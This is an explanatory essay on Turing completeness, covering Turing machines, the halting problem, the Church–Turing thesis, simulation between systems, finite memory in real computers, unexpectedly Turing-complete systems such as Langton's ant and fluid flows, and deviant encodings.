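# Turing completeness as a criterion for computers, and why "everything is a computer" says little

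## Turing machines, universal machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can be set up to compute anything that a Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an abstract device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, and it is still the usual standard for what a system can compute. Many people treat Turing completeness as the mark of a general-purpose computer. Others use the word "computer" more loosely, for anything whose behaviour a Turing machine could reproduce. That includes laptops, but it also seems to include brains, rivers and rocks.

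The sentence "the brain is a computer" can say a lot or very little, depending on what "computer" means. In the Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas says that brains are computers and adds, "I mean it very literally". The neuroscientists Richards and Lillicrap (2022), in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, also call the brain literally a computer, using a definition from computer science of a computer as physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. They grant that the word is used differently elsewhere. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) makes the same claim but uses different criteria, under which the brain is probably not a digital computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out a similar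 difficulty with rocks. Nobody sells them as computers, but it takes work to state what a rock lacks that a calculator has, or what a calculator lacks that a computer has.

The exact definitions come from a paper about the foundations of mathematics.

### A machine that adds

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did long calculations by rote, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on these people. In place of their paper, the machine has an endless tape divided into squares. Each square holds one symbol from a finite set, and at any moment all but finitely many squares are blank. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which correspond to the human computer's states of mind.

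A finite table of rules determines everything the machine does. For each combination of a current state q and a scanned symbol s, the table gives a symbol s′ to write, a direction D to move (one square left or right) and a next state q′. This can be written as a function, δ(q, s) = (s′, D, q′). In the version most textbooks now use, the machine stops when it reaches a special halting state, and its answer is whatever is then on the tape.

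The philosopher Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, gives a small example on the way to an argument about minds. It is a machine with four states that adds two numbers. A row of two 1s stands for 2, a row of three 1s stands for 3, and a single 0 separates them. The symbol 0 also serves as the blank. This is the whole machine:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
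|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move right, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 0, move left, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 0, move left, stay in state 3 | write 0, move left, go to state 4 |
| 4 | write 0, move right, halt | write 1, move left, stay in state 4 |

To add 2 and 3, the machine starts in state 1 on square 1, with 110111 written on squares 1 to 6. It moves right past the 1s on squares 1 and 2 without changing them. On square 3 it replaces the 0 that separates the numbers with a 1 and goes into state 2. The tape now holds six 1s in a row, one too many. In state 2 the head moves right across squares 4, 5 and 6 to the blank on square 7, then turns back in state 3. On square 6 the machine erases the extra 1 and goes into state 4. The head moves left over the five remaining 1s to the blank in front of them, then moves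 one square right and halts. The tape reads 11111, which is 5. The run takes 14 steps, and for any two numbers a and b above zero it takes 2(a + b) + 4.

The machine, the procedure and the function are distinct. The machine is the table. The procedure is the method that the table spells out: fill the gap, then remove a 1 from the far end. The function is the pairing of inputs with answers, in this case addition, and many procedures compute it. Another is to erase the first 1, move right to the gap and write a 1 there. On 110111 this takes 3 steps, where Eliasmith's machine takes 14, and it also leaves five 1s on the tape, one square further along. The table can also change while the procedure stays the same, since, as Turing remarked, one can always add irrelevant lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* distinguishes what a device computes from how it computes it,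 and the theory of computability deals almost entirely with what is computed.

The function a machine computes depends on both its table and an encoding, the translation between the symbols on the tape and the things they stand for. The encyclopedia's own adder represents a number n by n + 1 copies of the symbol 1, so that zero gets a mark too. If we read Eliasmith's machine by that convention, the input 110111 stands for 1 and 2, and the output 11111 stands for 4. The same table, going through the same 14 steps, now computes x + y + 1.

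Given an encoding, a function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine halts with the right value for every input. The definition sets no limit on steps or tape, and some Turing-computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. This is deliberate, because if a function cannot be computed even with unlimited tape and time, more memory or a faster processor will not help.

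### One machine that imitates all the others

The adder can only add. Multiplication needs a different table of rules, and testing for primes needs another. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of them all. This is possible because a table of rules is itself a finite piece of text.

Turing's own scheme for writing tables down is simple enough to follow by hand. State number i becomes the letter D followed by i copies of A. Symbol number j becomes D followed by j copies of C, so the blank, symbol number 0, is just D. L and R stand for left and right, and a semicolon ends each rule. Turing counted the printed figure 0 as symbol number 1, so the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print a 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA followed by a semicolon. Replacing each character with a digit (A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, L with 4, R with 5 and the semicolon with 7)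 turns this into 3133253117. A four-rule machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever becomes a 47-digit number in the same way, and anybody can recover the table from that number.

A universal Turing machine takes such a description as part of its input and imitates the machine described. One stretch of its tape holds the description, and another records the imitated machine's tape contents, head position and current state. The universal machine looks up the current state and scanned symbol in this record, then searches the description rule by rule for the one that begins with the same pair. It marks the instructions in that rule, copies out a new record with the changes made, and repeats the same cycle, whatever the imitated machine is for. Turing built up tables for these operations, which all involve finding, comparing, copying or erasing strings of letters.

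Turing commented that the rules can be "taken out and exchanged for others". A person who wants a different function changes the text on the tape without altering the machine. Ordinary computers likewise keep programs and data in one memory, though their memory is finite, unlike the universal machine's tape.

A machine's description, encoded as a number, can also be written on that machine's own tape as input. The main impossibility proof in the subject depends on this.

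### Functions that no Turing machine computes

People often say that a computer can compute anything. Counting is enough to refute them. Every Turing machine has a description number, so one can put all the machines in a single list, smallest number first. Now keep only the machines that halt with an answer on every whole number, and call the functions they compute f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. These are all the Turing-computable functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Define a new function g by

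g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

The function g differs from f₀ in its value at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from each fₙ at n. It is therefore not on the list, so no Turing machine computes it.

The same argument works against every other list of functions, so no list can contain every function on whole numbers. The set of these functions is therefore called uncountable. Turing machines form a countable set, so they compute only countably many functions. Removing those leaves uncountably many, and in that sense almost all functions on whole numbers are not Turing-computable.

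No Turing machine can compute g, although its definition looks like a recipe: find the nth machine on the list, run it on n, and add 1. Turing discussed this apparent contradiction. If a Turing machine could follow the whole recipe, it would compute g and so would be on the list. The step it cannot carry out is finding the nth machine. The list contains only machines that answer on every input, so finding the nth one requires excluding those that run for ever on some inputs, and the argument shows that no Turing machine can do this.

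The halting problem is the best-known result of this kind. The problem is to find a method that decides, given the description of any Turing machine T and any input w, whether T eventually halts on w. Suppose a Turing machine H did this correctly in every case. Then we could use H to build another machine, D. Given the description of a machine T, D runs H to check whether T halts on its own description. D then loops forever if T would halt, and halts if T would not.

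If D halts when run on its own description, then H outputs yes, so D loops. If D loops, then H outputs no, so D halts. Both cases are contradictions, and D can be built from H using only ordinary operations, so H cannot exist.

A universal machine can partly solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given Turing machine T halts on a given input. It can imitate T step by step, so if T halts, the imitation will eventually show this. But if T has not halted yet, there is no general rule for when to stop waiting. The problem is still well defined, because each machine either halts on a given input or does not. The function with value 1 for "halts" and 0 for "does not halt" therefore has a correct value in every case, but no Turing machine can compute it. Saying that a system computes nothing beyond what Turing machines compute thus excludes some well-defined mathematical functions,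 including this one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the halting problem in its present form goes back to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, although textbooks usually credit Turing with the proof that no machine can solve it. Turing's machines wrote out the digits of a real number and were supposed never to stop. He proved that no machine can tell in general whether a given machine will go on producing digits for ever, or whether it will ever print a 0. His reasoning is closely related to the proof for the halting problem.

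### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing wanted these results in order to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, named in his paper's title. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called it the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. The problem is to find a method that decides, for any formula of a basic system of logic, whether the formula is provable. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this. To conclude that no method can, he also needed to argue that a Turing machine can carry out any such method.

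The Church–Turing thesis is that every function whose values a person can get by an effective method is Turing-computable. Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result after finitely many steps when carried out correctly, and could in principle be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper and no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. Nobody disputes the converse, that every Turing-computable function can be computed by an effective method, since a person can work through a Turing machine's table by rote. The thesis has both names because the American logician Alonzo Church put forward an equivalent claim in the same year as Turing.

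Much of the evidence for the thesis is that people who tried to define effective methods in quite different ways ended up with the same functions. Church used two definitions, lambda-definability, which rests on repeated substitution in formulas, and recursiveness, which had grown out of several decades of work on functions defined step by step. He and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions of positive integers. When Turing heard of this work, he added an appendix to his paper outlining a proof that his machines compute the same functions. Emil Post's systems for rewriting strings of letters also turned out to define these functions, as did two later formal models of calculation, register machines and Markov algorithms.

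Adding tapes to a Turing machine, making its tape two-dimensional, or letting it choose between several next moves does not enlarge the class of computable functions either. Claude Shannon showed that any Turing machine can be replaced by one with only two symbols, or by one with only two states if more symbols are allowed. Kurt Gödel was struck by this stability. Computability seemed to him to have an "absolute definition" that does not depend on the choice of formalism, whereas whether a statement is provable depends on the formal system used.

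The agreement of these definitions is good evidence that logicians had found a natural class of functions, but weaker evidence that the class contains every function that an effective method can compute. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, a mistake that all the definitions share. There is a precedent for a class that left some functions out. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that people can plainly calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive, meaning that it cannot be built up using only loops whose length is fixed in advance. Before then, one might have hoped that the primitive recursive functions were all the functions that anyone could calculate by rote.

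Turing's paper gives a more direct argument, which starts from the person doing the calculation. A human computer can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would differ by arbitrarily little. Turing thought the same was true of states of mind. People can also take in only a limited amount at a glance: most readers have to count the digits to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. And they can shift their gaze only a limited distance between steps without losing their place. If the work is divided into steps so small that each changes at most one symbol, it can be done by a machine that scans a bounded number of squares, moves a bounded distance and has a finite table. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate that machine one square at a time. Turing offered another version of the argument for anyone who doubted that a finite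 table could capture a state of mind. In this version, the person stops after every step and writes a note with instructions for continuing, so the notes and the symbols on the paper determine the whole calculation.

This argument persuaded Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", though he later wrote that the mind develops as people use it, so the number of distinguishable states of mind might grow without limit. Turing did not regard his own argument as a proof and described all such arguments as appeals to intuition. Several logicians have since derived versions of the thesis from axioms, but whether the axioms fit the informal idea of an effective method is a question much like the original one. A refutation would be easier to recognise, since it would require a procedure that people can follow by rote and that yields a function no Turing machine computes.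 Nobody has produced such a procedure in ninety years.

In this original sense, the thesis is about what people can calculate by following instructions. It does not cover every possible machine, let alone every physical process. Church, Turing and Post were all analysing what a person can calculate by rote, so the agreement of their definitions is not evidence about what other machines or physical processes can do. The claim that physical processes, or physical computations, are also at most Turing-computable is the physical Church–Turing thesis, and its truth depends on the laws of physics.

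### Weaker and stronger machines

Some abstract machines are less powerful than a Turing machine. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, so its memory is just the number of states available, according to *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*. Such a machine cannot check whether a row of 1s is followed by equally many 0s if the row can be arbitrarily long. With k states, it must end up in the same state after reading at least two different numbers of 1s between 0 and k, and it cannot distinguish those numbers when it reads the 0s.

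An oracle machine, which Turing introduced in 1939, is a Turing machine that can at any point query an "oracle" about questions of some fixed kind and receive the correct answer in one step. If the questions are about which Turing machines halt, the oracle machine can compute functions that no ordinary Turing machine can. However, its procedure is not an effective method, because a person with pencil and paper has no instructions for working out the oracle's answers.

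## Turing completeness and Turing equivalence

Oracle machines can compute more than Turing machines, and finite-state machines can compute less. To compare systems in general, computer scientists ask which ones can simulate which. Listing the functions that each system computes is not enough, because systems often work on different things, such as rows of symbols, whole numbers, formulas, or patterns of black and white squares.

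### Ordering systems by power

Boker and Dershowitz (2005), in *Comparing Computational Power*, define simulation exactly. They treat a system as a set of functions and ignore how it computes them. System B can simulate system A if a single encoding ρ translates A's inputs and outputs into B's, without giving two things the same code, and for every function g that A computes, B computes a function f with

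f(ρ(x)) = ρ(g(x)) for every x.

Translating an input and running B on it must give the same result as running A on the original input and translating the answer. Suppose A doubles whole numbers, B works on rows of 1s, and the translation ρ turns each number into that many 1s. Since ρ(3) = 111, B has to turn 111 into 111111, which is ρ(6). If A runs forever without giving an answer, B must not give one either.

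We can write A ≤ B for "B can simulate A". This relation is reflexive, since any system can simulate itself using an encoding that changes nothing. It is also transitive, meaning that if B can simulate A and C can simulate B, then C can simulate A. We apply the first encoding and then the second, and different inputs still get different codes. By transitivity, we can show that a system can simulate every Turing machine by showing that it can simulate one universal machine, or any other system that can simulate every Turing machine.

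Simulation is not symmetric. Turing machines can simulate any programming language in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, but no such language can simulate all Turing machines. Boker and Dershowitz prove this for every possible encoding. Suppose such a language could simulate all Turing machines under some encoding ρ. Adding 1 is a Turing-computable function, so the language must have a program that turns ρ(n) into ρ(n + 1). Running that program n times, starting from ρ(0), gives ρ(n). The number of repetitions is known in advance, so the language can compute ρ itself. Let t(n) be the smallest number whose code is larger than Ack(n, n), where Ack is Ackermann's function. A Turing machine can compute t by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the language must have a program that turns ρ(n) into ρ(t(n)). The language can therefore compute ρ(n) from n, and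 then ρ(t(n)), which is larger than Ack(n, n). But Ack(n, n) grows faster than any function the language can compute, so no such encoding exists.

B is strictly more powerful than A only if B can simulate A and no encoding lets A simulate B. It is not enough for B to compute all of A's functions and some others, as Boker and Dershowitz show with a small example. For each Turing-computable function f on whole numbers, they define a new function that turns an even number n into 2f(n/2) and leaves odd numbers alone. The new functions are all computable, but they don't include every computable function; adding 1, for example, is missing. Yet if we encode each n as 2n, the new functions can simulate every computable function, so they are as powerful as the larger set that contains them.

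Two systems are equivalent if each can simulate the other. This relation is reflexive and transitive, and it is symmetric because the condition is the same whichever system comes first. It is therefore an equivalence relation, and it sorts systems into equivalence classes.

### The two bounds

A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, which puts a lower bound on its power. It is at most Turing-computable if Turing machines can simulate it, which puts an upper bound on its power. A Turing equivalent system meets both bounds. Programmers often say "Turing complete" when they mean "Turing equivalent". This rarely causes trouble with programming languages, since any language that runs on an ordinary computer meets the upper bound. Other systems can meet either bound without meeting the other.

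| System | Lower bound: can it simulate every Turing machine? | Upper bound: can a Turing machine simulate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes |
| Language with only bounded loops | no | yes |
| Lambda calculus | yes | yes |
| Game of Life | yes | yes |
| Turing machine with a halting oracle | yes | no |

A simple thermostat has two states, heating on and heating off. It switches on when the room is too cold, off when the room is too warm, and otherwise stays as it is. A Turing machine can follow these rules, but the thermostat cannot simulate every Turing machine because it can store nothing beyond its current state. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a similar device, a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that stops it and a lamp that lights in one position. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-two logarithm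 of its number of states. The wheel's capacity is about 1.6, compared with about 165,000 for the computer then running at Manchester. Strictly, wheels and thermostats move continuously, but Turing thought it convenient to treat such machines as if they jumped between states.

A language with only bounded loops can do much more, including multiplication and testing for primes. But all its programs halt, and this alone keeps it below the lower bound. If we list its programs for functions on whole numbers as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and define g(n) = pₙ(n) + 1, then, as before, no program on the list computes g. But this time a Turing machine can compute g, because it can find the nth program by checking spelling and grammar, and that program always halts. So there is a function that a Turing machine can compute and the language cannot.

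The lambda calculus, one of Church's two definitions of computability, has only functions and a rule for substituting arguments into them. It has no built-in numbers, so Church encoded each number n as a function that applies another function n times. For example, 2 becomes λf.λx.f(f(x)), which applies f twice. To add 2 and 3, one applies f three times and then twice more. The expression (λx.x x)(λx.x x) turns back into itself at every substitution, and variants of it give loops of unlimited length, which the bounded-loop language lacks. A Turing machine can in turn evaluate lambda expressions, because substitution is only an operation on strings of symbols.

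The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is played on an infinite grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other square dies or stays dead. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can carry signals. Collisions between them can act as logic gates, and enough of these gates can form a universal machine, so the game is Turing complete. A Turing machine can also compute each generation of any pattern that starts with finitely many live squares, so the game is Turing equivalent as well.

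A Turing machine with a halting oracle meets the lower bound, since it can ignore the oracle and run as an ordinary Turing machine. It breaks the upper bound because it computes the halting function. Boker and Dershowitz prove that no encoding lets ordinary Turing machines simulate it. Any workable encoding must let Turing machines add 1 to encoded numbers, so they can produce the code of any number by starting from the code for 0 and repeatedly adding 1. A Turing machine could then encode an input, run the supposed simulation and decode the answer, and so compute the halting function, which no Turing machine can do.

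Turing equivalent systems can all compute the same functions, given an encoding and unlimited time and memory, but they need not share anything else. The definition of simulation leaves out a system's steps, material, memory use and, as Turing noted, speed. Turing concluded that it cannot matter in theory that modern digital computers and nervous systems are both electrical. He reasoned that all digital computers are equivalent "in a sense", and that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have used wheels and cards. The argument holds for what a machine can compute, but it would need another premise for other questions.

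### Complete and universal

*Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two terms that many writers use interchangeably. Demski calls an abstract machine Turing-universal if, for every Turing machine T, feeding it some sequence of bits first makes it imitate T exactly. The machine must take bits as input and produce bits as output, with no translation. Turing completeness allows translation, so it can apply to a formula language or a video game as well as to a machine. Universality is useful for studying Turing machines themselves, and completeness for comparing different kinds of system.

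On these definitions, the lambda calculus is Turing complete but not Turing-universal. One can write an expression that behaves like T when given translated 0s and 1s. But no initial input guarantees that all later input will be translated 0s and 1s, so one cannot lock the system into behaving like T. Demski argues that this matters for Solomonoff's prior, a theoretical prediction method that assigns probabilities to data by feeding random bits to a universal machine. The total error of Solomonoff's prior exceeds that of the best computable method by at most a constant. According to Demski, a prior based on the lambda calculus would only keep its error within a fixed multiple of the best method's. Some commenters objected that a suitable construction with lambda expressions would do just as well, and Demski set out the intended construction in a follow-up, *Lambda Calculus Prior*. This dispute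 does not affect which functions the lambda calculus can compute.

Demski acknowledges that this terminology is not standard. Many writers say "universal" where Demski says "complete", while others use "universal" for single machines and "complete" for whole formalisms. In 1950, Turing called digital computers "universal" because they can mimic any discrete-state machine, given enough storage and speed.

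### A laptop's memory is finite

The storage condition is a problem for anyone who wants to define computers by Turing completeness. A laptop's 16 gigabytes of working memory hold about 137 billion bits, so even without its disk the laptop has around 2 to the power of 137 billion states. Because this number is finite, the laptop is strictly speaking a finite-state machine, like the thermostat. Without new input, it must either halt or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. One could therefore solve its halting problem by waiting for as many steps as it has states. This would be hopeless in practice, since 300 bits already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at 10⁸⁰. Still, everything anyone has ever built has finite storage, so none of it is Turing complete in the strict sense.

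The usual answer is that a laptop would be Turing complete if its memory could grow without limit. Turing similarly argued in 1950 that although most actual computers have a finite store, there is no theoretical difficulty in imagining "more and more being added as required". The memory never has to be infinite, because a Turing machine has used only finitely many squares after any finite number of steps. We could give it a short tape and attach another square whenever the head reaches the end.

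The same repair would not make a thermostat Turing complete. Adding memory would change nothing, because none of the thermostat's rules reads or writes memory. The online essay *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent* explains the difference with a version of the repair that tests whether the same program keeps giving correct answers as memory and time increase. A program that checks whether a row of 1s is followed by equally many 0s can keep a count, so it needs no changes when the rows get longer. A finite-state machine doing the same check would eventually need a new table of rules, which would make it a different machine.

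Real computers do not pass even this test as easily as they seem to. One commenter on the essay points out that a program for the 6502, a processor used in early home computers, cannot address more than 64 kilobytes of memory. Modern machines have longer addresses, but their length is still fixed. The official definition of the programming language C imposes the same limitation, whatever computer runs it. According to the question *Is C actually Turing-complete*, people who implement C can choose the size of the numbers it uses to measure memory, but that size must be finite. For any Turing machine that halts, some size is large enough, but no single size is large enough for all of them. The blogger fanf concludes that C's memory makes it a finite-state machine, typically with about 2 to the power of 2⁶⁴ states.

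The program can get round this by using external storage, which fanf also considers. A tape drive needs no addresses if the program can only tell it to move one place left or right. This is also closer to Turing's 1936 machine, which used a tape in place of paper. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, points out that Turing at that time counted only the finite set of internal states as memory, not the tape, and justified the design by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited". A Turing machine is thus a finite device with unlimited tape, so a laptop with unlimited tape would be one too.

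No such supply exists. The essay's critics argue that there are only so many atoms, so some Turing-computable problems will always be too large for any physical device. Its author replies that this limit comes from physics, not from the program, and comes to see the dispute as largely one of definition. The critics are right that no physical laptop is Turing complete, but the repair works for designs, such as a programming language, or a processor together with a way of attaching more storage. Rapaport makes a similar distinction in *What is a Computer?* when he remarks that an iMac is arguably not a Turing machine, although a universal Turing machine can model it.

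Turing completeness can therefore separate laptops from thermostats only if we consider what their designs could compute with unlimited storage. The upper bound holds without this assumption, because a Turing machine can simulate any finite-state machine.

### Ants, slides and fluids

Many designs meet the lower bound. Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems that turned out to be Turing complete although nobody had intended it, or although they look far too simple. One is Langton's ant, which walks on an endless grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and steps forward. Its inventor, Christopher Langton, suspected that it might be as powerful as a Turing machine because it can return to marks it made earlier and so use the grid as memory, but it took 14 years for anyone to prove this.

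Another example is a single instruction, mov, which copies data between the processor and memory in most personal computers. A program can make decisions using only this copying. To test whether two numbers x and y are equal, it writes 0 at memory address x, writes 1 at address y, and then reads address x. The result is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. Programmers have built a version of the video game *Doom* from steps like this, repeated in a loop.

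Microsoft PowerPoint's animations can also implement a Turing machine, even without PowerPoint's built-in programming language. A person has to keep clicking to advance the slides, so Gwern finds such cases less satisfying. But only one thing on the slide is active at a time, so the person makes no choices, and a clock that clicked at regular intervals would do equally well.

The physicist Cristopher Moore asked in 1991 whether a moving fluid could compute, and the mathematician Terence Tao later raised a similar question. *Towards a Fluid Computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) describes a steady flow that can simulate a universal Turing machine. The input determines where a particle starts, and the particle enters a certain region of the fluid if and only if the machine halts on that input.

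Cardona and colleagues start from Moore's idea of turning a tape into a point on a square. The symbols on each side of the head give one coordinate, written in base 3 with the digit 2 for the symbol 1 and the digit 0 for the symbol 0. If one side reads 101 and is otherwise blank, its coordinate is 0.202 in base 3, or 20/27. Moving the head shifts these digits, so each step of the machine corresponds to stretching and rearranging finitely many blocks of the square. They extend this rearrangement to a smooth map of a disk, then build a three-dimensional flow that carries each particle away from the disk and back to the point where the map sends it. Each circuit carries out one step of the computation. As a result, no general method can tell whether a particle in this flow will ever reach a given region.

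This does not make a river Turing complete. The fluid in the construction has no viscosity, and it flows through a curved space whose distances the mathematicians chose so that the flow would obey the equations of fluid motion. They also have a version in ordinary space, but it needs infinite energy. The tape is written in the digits of the particle's position, so a symbol a hundred cells from the head shifts the particle by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of the width of the square, and a tiny disturbance would erase it. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing Universality of the Incompressible Euler Equations and a Conjecture of Moore*, note that no system on a compact space, roughly one that is limited in extent, can simulate a universal machine in a way that survives small disturbances. The fluid needs more precision to hold a longer tape, as a laptop needs more memory, but an engineer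 can add memory far more easily.

Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, infers from results about very small machines that universality "takes very little", and that it seems harder to design an interesting language without it than with it. Some researchers still deliberately design languages that are not Turing complete, because it is much easier to prove things about programs that are certain to halt. Small changes can also determine whether a system is Turing complete. Gwern notes that arithmetic with addition and multiplication is Turing complete, but stops being so if multiplication is removed. Gwern also lists as an open question whether planets moving under gravity, without collisions, can simulate every Turing machine.

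### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram turned this abundance into a general principle. His principle of computational equivalence is that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. According to this principle, no process in nature exceeds the upper bound, so nothing works like a halting oracle, and almost every process that is not obviously simple meets the lower bound, so hardly anything lies between a thermostat and a universal machine.

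Much of the support comes from tiny programs. Rule 110 works on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a particular Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal, and a student, Alex Smith, won it by proving that it is. In *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, Wolfram (2007) replies to logicians and computer scientists who were debating the prize, and discusses what such machines can teach us. Part of the debate was about which encodings a proof of universality may use.

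These results show that some very simple rules are universal. They are weaker evidence that almost all complicated-looking processes are, because complicated behaviour does not prove universality, and people have to prove it for each system separately. Critics also find the principle too vague to test. If a complicated-looking process turned out not to be universal, a defender could say it was simple after all, or one of the rare exceptions that "almost all" allows.

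In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that lie between the two extremes. No Turing machine can solve them, but they are easier than the halting problem, because even an oracle for one of them would not enable a Turing machine to solve the halting problem. A system can therefore be impossible to predict by any general method without being Turing complete. Wolfram replies that the known examples are artificial and have universal computation going on inside them. This is a reasonable defence of "almost all", though it leaves open how common such cases are in nature.

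The word "sophisticated" also implies more than Turing equivalence does. If a turbulent stream and a brain were both Turing equivalent, they could compute the same functions given suitable encodings and unlimited resources, but they would not necessarily be equally intelligent or equally complex in any other respect. Even if the principle were true, it would not imply that everything is Turing complete, because it excludes obviously simple processes such as the operation of a thermostat.

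## What counts as simulating a Turing machine

Any claim that a system is Turing complete depends on a translation that puts a Turing machine's input into the system and reads the answer back out. If the translation may do any amount of computation, even the digits of pi are Turing complete. Demski reports this argument in *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* and credits it to Philip Parker. Even with the lambda calculus, we need some computation to find the output and translate it, and we can use that computation to search the digits of pi for whatever answer we want.

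To multiply 6 by 7, for example, the translator searches the digits of pi for 42, which first appears at the 92nd and 93rd decimal places. The argument assumes that pi contains every finite string of digits. If it does not, the sequence 123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, would work instead.

If a translator picks out 42 from the digits of pi as the answer to 6 × 7, the translator does the computing. It can stop at 42 only if it has already worked out the product. Pi also contains 41, starting at the second decimal place, and nothing in the digits marks 42 as the answer. To find the output of a long program in pi, someone would first have to run the program.

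The definition of simulation given earlier also excludes pi, because it requires a single encoding for inputs and outputs, fixed in advance. The function that takes n to the nth decimal of pi has only ten possible outputs, so under any one encoding it can simulate only functions with at most ten different values. It cannot simulate adding 1, which has infinitely many. Demski thinks that obviously bad arguments of this kind are easy to block, but that it remains unclear how much computation a translation may contain. One commenter proposed that the translator should not be Turing complete, but conceded that this makes the definition refer to itself.

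### Encodings that contain the answer

A single fixed encoding can also smuggle in an answer. Suppose we number all the Turing machines and ask which of them halt when they start on a blank tape. No Turing machine can decide this in general. Now suppose we change the way we write numbers. The even numerals 0, 2, 4 and so on stand, in order, for the numbers of the machines that halt, and the odd numerals stand for the rest. If machines 0, 3 and 4 halt and machines 1, 2 and 5 do not, the notation begins like this:

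| Number of the machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it halt? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A Turing machine that receives a number in this notation only has to check whether the last digit is even. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, describe the same trick for any set of numbers that no Turing machine can decide. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings*, call such schemes deviant and describe several that let Turing machines solve the halting problem by changing how we write the input or how we read the output.

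Here, too, the translator has already solved the problem. To ask about machine 3, we have to know that its numeral is 2, which requires knowing which of the machines 0 to 3 halt. The notation also makes it impossible for a Turing machine to add 1 in general. Adding 1 to the number 2 means turning the numeral 3 into the numeral 2, and adding 1 again means turning 2 into 4. If a Turing machine could do this for every number, we could start from the numeral for 0, add 1 until we reached the machine we were interested in, and tell from the last digit whether it halts.

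A rule against such notations is harder to state. The logician Richard Montague noted in 1960 that the natural rule, admitting only "effective" encodings, relies on the notion that the theory of computability is meant to explain. In 1982 Shapiro proposed accepting a notation for whole numbers if and only if a mechanical procedure can turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. Decimal, binary and Roman numerals pass this test, but the notation in the table fails. If a notation passes and has only one numeral for each number, we can translate it mechanically into rows of strokes and back by generating the numerals in order and counting them.

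Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, traces the problem to Turing's argument about human computers. Turing limited how many symbols a person can take in at once and how far the person's gaze can move, but not what the symbols may stand for. Someone using a deviant notation could respect these limits and still compute functions that the Church–Turing thesis classes as uncomputable. Rescorla accepts the thesis and adds the condition that the person must be able to work out mechanically which number a numeral stands for. But this condition already uses the idea of computing a number from a numeral. Rescorla concludes that Turing's account is illuminating but does not define computation with numbers in simpler terms.

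Allowing any notation would avoid the circle, but it would make uncountably many functions beyond the Turing-computable ones computable. Requiring a function to be computable in every notation would also avoid it, but Shapiro proved that the only functions that meet this requirement are those that, with finitely many exceptions, always give the same value or return their input unchanged.

Rescorla thinks that Shapiro's test comes close but does not explain why a notation is usable, and offers a notation that passes the test although nobody could read it. The notation starts from an infinite set that contains 0 and that no Turing machine can decide, with its members listed in increasing order as y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. The numerals are arranged in rows, so that the first row stands for y₀, the second for y₁ and y₀ + 1, the third for y₂, y₁ + 1 and y₀ + 2, and so on. Adding 1 is easy, because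 the next number is always one row down and one place to the right. But no mechanical procedure can tell which number a numeral stands for, because such a procedure could be used to decide the set. The example works only because some numbers have several numerals. If every number has exactly one, Shapiro's and Rescorla's conditions admit the same notations, and the two philosophers disagree only about which condition is fundamental.

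Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing against the charge of circularity in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010). They attribute to him a "notational thesis" that whatever numerical work a human computer can do, they could do equally well with rows of strokes. Shapiro and colleagues regard this thesis as equivalent to Shapiro's test if we ignore limits of time and paper, as computability theory always does.

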